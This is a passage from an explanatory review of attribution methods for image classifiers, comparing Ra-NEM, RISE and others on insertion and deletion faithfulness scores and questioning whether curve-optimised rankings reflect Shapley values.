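| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| NEMt | 0.505 | 0.440 | 0.304 | 0.443 | 0.423 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 | 0.422 |
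| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.502 | 0.254 | 0.390 |
| Smooth Pixel Mask | 0.436 | 0.251 | 0.474 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 | 0.374 |

NEMt, an earlier explainer from the same family, learns a single mask instead of a ranking. Information Bottleneck Attribution averaged 0.455 on the three convolutional networks, compared with 0.490 for Ra-NEM.

Ra-NEM has the best average because it does fairly well on every classifier, while RISE's scores range from 0.253 to 0.568. However, Ra-NEM came fifth on VGG16, and its leads over RISE on ResNet50 and over Integrated Gradients on the ViT did not meet the researchers' significance threshold. On ConvNeXt, the paper's main text gives Ra-NEM a lead of 0.095 over NEMt, but the scores in the supplement differ by only 0.028.

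The supplement also changes the result for FORgrad, a filter that removes fine-grained noise from gradient maps. The main paper compares filtered ResNet50 scores with unfiltered scores averaged over all four classifiers, which makes the filter seem to help all three gradient methods. When the unfiltered scores also come from ResNet50, the filter helps only Integrated Gradients (from 0.397 to 0.407), and it lowers the score of Saliency, the plain gradient method, from 0.396 to 0.308. Ra-NEM scores far higher in both comparisons.

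Møller and colleagues ran three further tests. The first measured how much of a picture must be set to zero, starting with the most important pixels, before the predicted class changes. On ResNet50, the share was 16.8% with Ra-NEM's ranking and 24.2% with RISE's. On ConvNeXt, it was 21.2% with Ra-NEM's and 43.8% with RISE's. This is a good result for Ra-NEM, but the test measures a point on the exclusion curve, so it is not independent of the main score.

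The robustness test measures how much a map changes when the picture changes slightly. Ra-NEM had the lowest average (0.152, against 0.362 for RISE), although some methods were steadier on ResNet50 and ConvNeXt. The randomisation test measures the correlation between maps made before and after scrambling the classifier's weights. If an explanation depends on the classifier, its map should change completely and the correlation should be near zero. Ra-NEM's four correlations ranged from −0.096 to 0.182 and averaged 0.051, partly because positive and negative values cancelled out. All four are small, but scrambling the weights also scrambles the explainer's only input, so its map would probably change in any case.

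Neither test measures whether the ranking is right for a given image. In some of the examples where Ra-NEM did worst, it had confused foreground and background or chosen the wrong object. Møller and colleagues think this happens because the trained network predicts a map without checking it against the classifier's output.

### Nested sets and areas that sum to one

In theory, Ra-NEM's training finds the best $k$ pixels for every $k$, but only if the best set of $k$ pixels is always contained in the best set of $k+1$. Møller and colleagues call this assumption monotonicity. Under it, a single ranking can be the best at every step.

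The bicycle is a counterexample to this assumption. Its best single region is the saddle and its best pair is the two wheels, so no ranking can be best at both sizes. The ranking with the largest area puts the wheels first, which gives a lower score after one region but a higher score after two. In general, a ranking trained to maximise the area is a compromise between sizes, so its top tenth need not be the best tenth of the picture.

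Møller and colleagues concede that monotonicity is unrealistic for many models, but argue that the training still makes sense without it. That seems right, since a ranking with the largest area exists whether or not the sets are nested. They also argue that every method that gives one map per picture implicitly makes the same assumption. This is true of maps meant to show the best set of each size, but a Shapley map divides credit among the regions and is not meant to show those sets, so Shapley values are well defined even for the bicycle.

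They also state that the insertion and deletion areas sum to one if both tests use the same replacement, and conclude that their insertion results hold for deletion too. Their text describes deletion as removing the most important features first, but their formula removes the least important first and plots one minus the probability. This produces the inclusion curve reversed left to right and flipped vertically, so the two areas sum to one by construction, apart from a tiny difference at the end points.

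The usual deletion test gives no such guarantee. In the three-region picture, the two areas for the order A, B, C are 0.633 and 0.300, which sum to 0.933. In the picture of two dogs, a ranking that starts with one whole dog scores 0.625 on both tests, for a total of 1.25. Schinagl and colleagues used the same starting image for both tests. With a black starting image on ViT-B/16, AHA's areas are 0.569 and 0.120, which sum to 0.689.

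Ra-NEM's training therefore optimises only insertion, so something else must explain its good deletion results. MDA's insertion-only order and Zhang and McMillan's unrestricted maps both did badly on deletion, possibly because those two methods fitted each picture separately, whereas a network trained on thousands of pictures has to learn patterns that many of them share. Training with three different replacements may also have helped. But neither Ra-NEM nor AHA has been given the black-picture test, which would check for shortcuts more directly.

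### Importance by definition or by proxy

Whether it makes sense to optimise the curve depends on what the curve is used for. Møller and colleagues wrote *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, as its title indicates, for readers who accept insertion and deletion as a measure of importance. For those readers, it makes more sense to train on the curve than to estimate Shapley values, since even the exact Shapley ranking can have a smaller area than another ranking. They still have reason to worry about shortcuts, because few people would accept an explanation method that can make a classifier predict "dog" from a black picture.

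Schinagl and colleagues are more cautious and call the two tests "proxy measures" of explanation quality. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which trains maps on a similar curve, is more cautious still and concludes that a successful example on a vision transformer "merely validates" that the algorithm transfers to such networks. This caution is sensible for any score that a method was trained to maximise.

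The problem is more serious when the score is used to judge Shapley estimates, because a method can come first without estimating Shapley values at all. A high score therefore doesn't show that a method estimates them well. In Møller and colleagues' comparison, the only method based on Shapley values was Grad-SHAP, which approximates them using gradients. It averaged 0.343, while Ra-NEM, which never estimates a Shapley value, averaged 0.494. Møller and colleagues write that only the order of Ra-NEM's values has any meaning. Unlike FastSHAP, whose values must fit the classifier's output on randomly drawn subsets, Ra-NEM chooses its own subsets and only has to make the output high, so nothing in its training favours Shapley values over other numbers that produce a better order.

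Neither Møller and colleagues nor Schinagl and colleagues compare their maps with reference Shapley values. MDA would be the easiest to check, because it ranks the same kind of 196 patches for which Covert and colleagues computed reference values with KernelSHAP. The rank correlation between MDA's ranking and the KernelSHAP values, on the same classifier and with the same rule for hidden patches, would show how far a ranking optimised for the curve departs from the Shapley order on real photographs.
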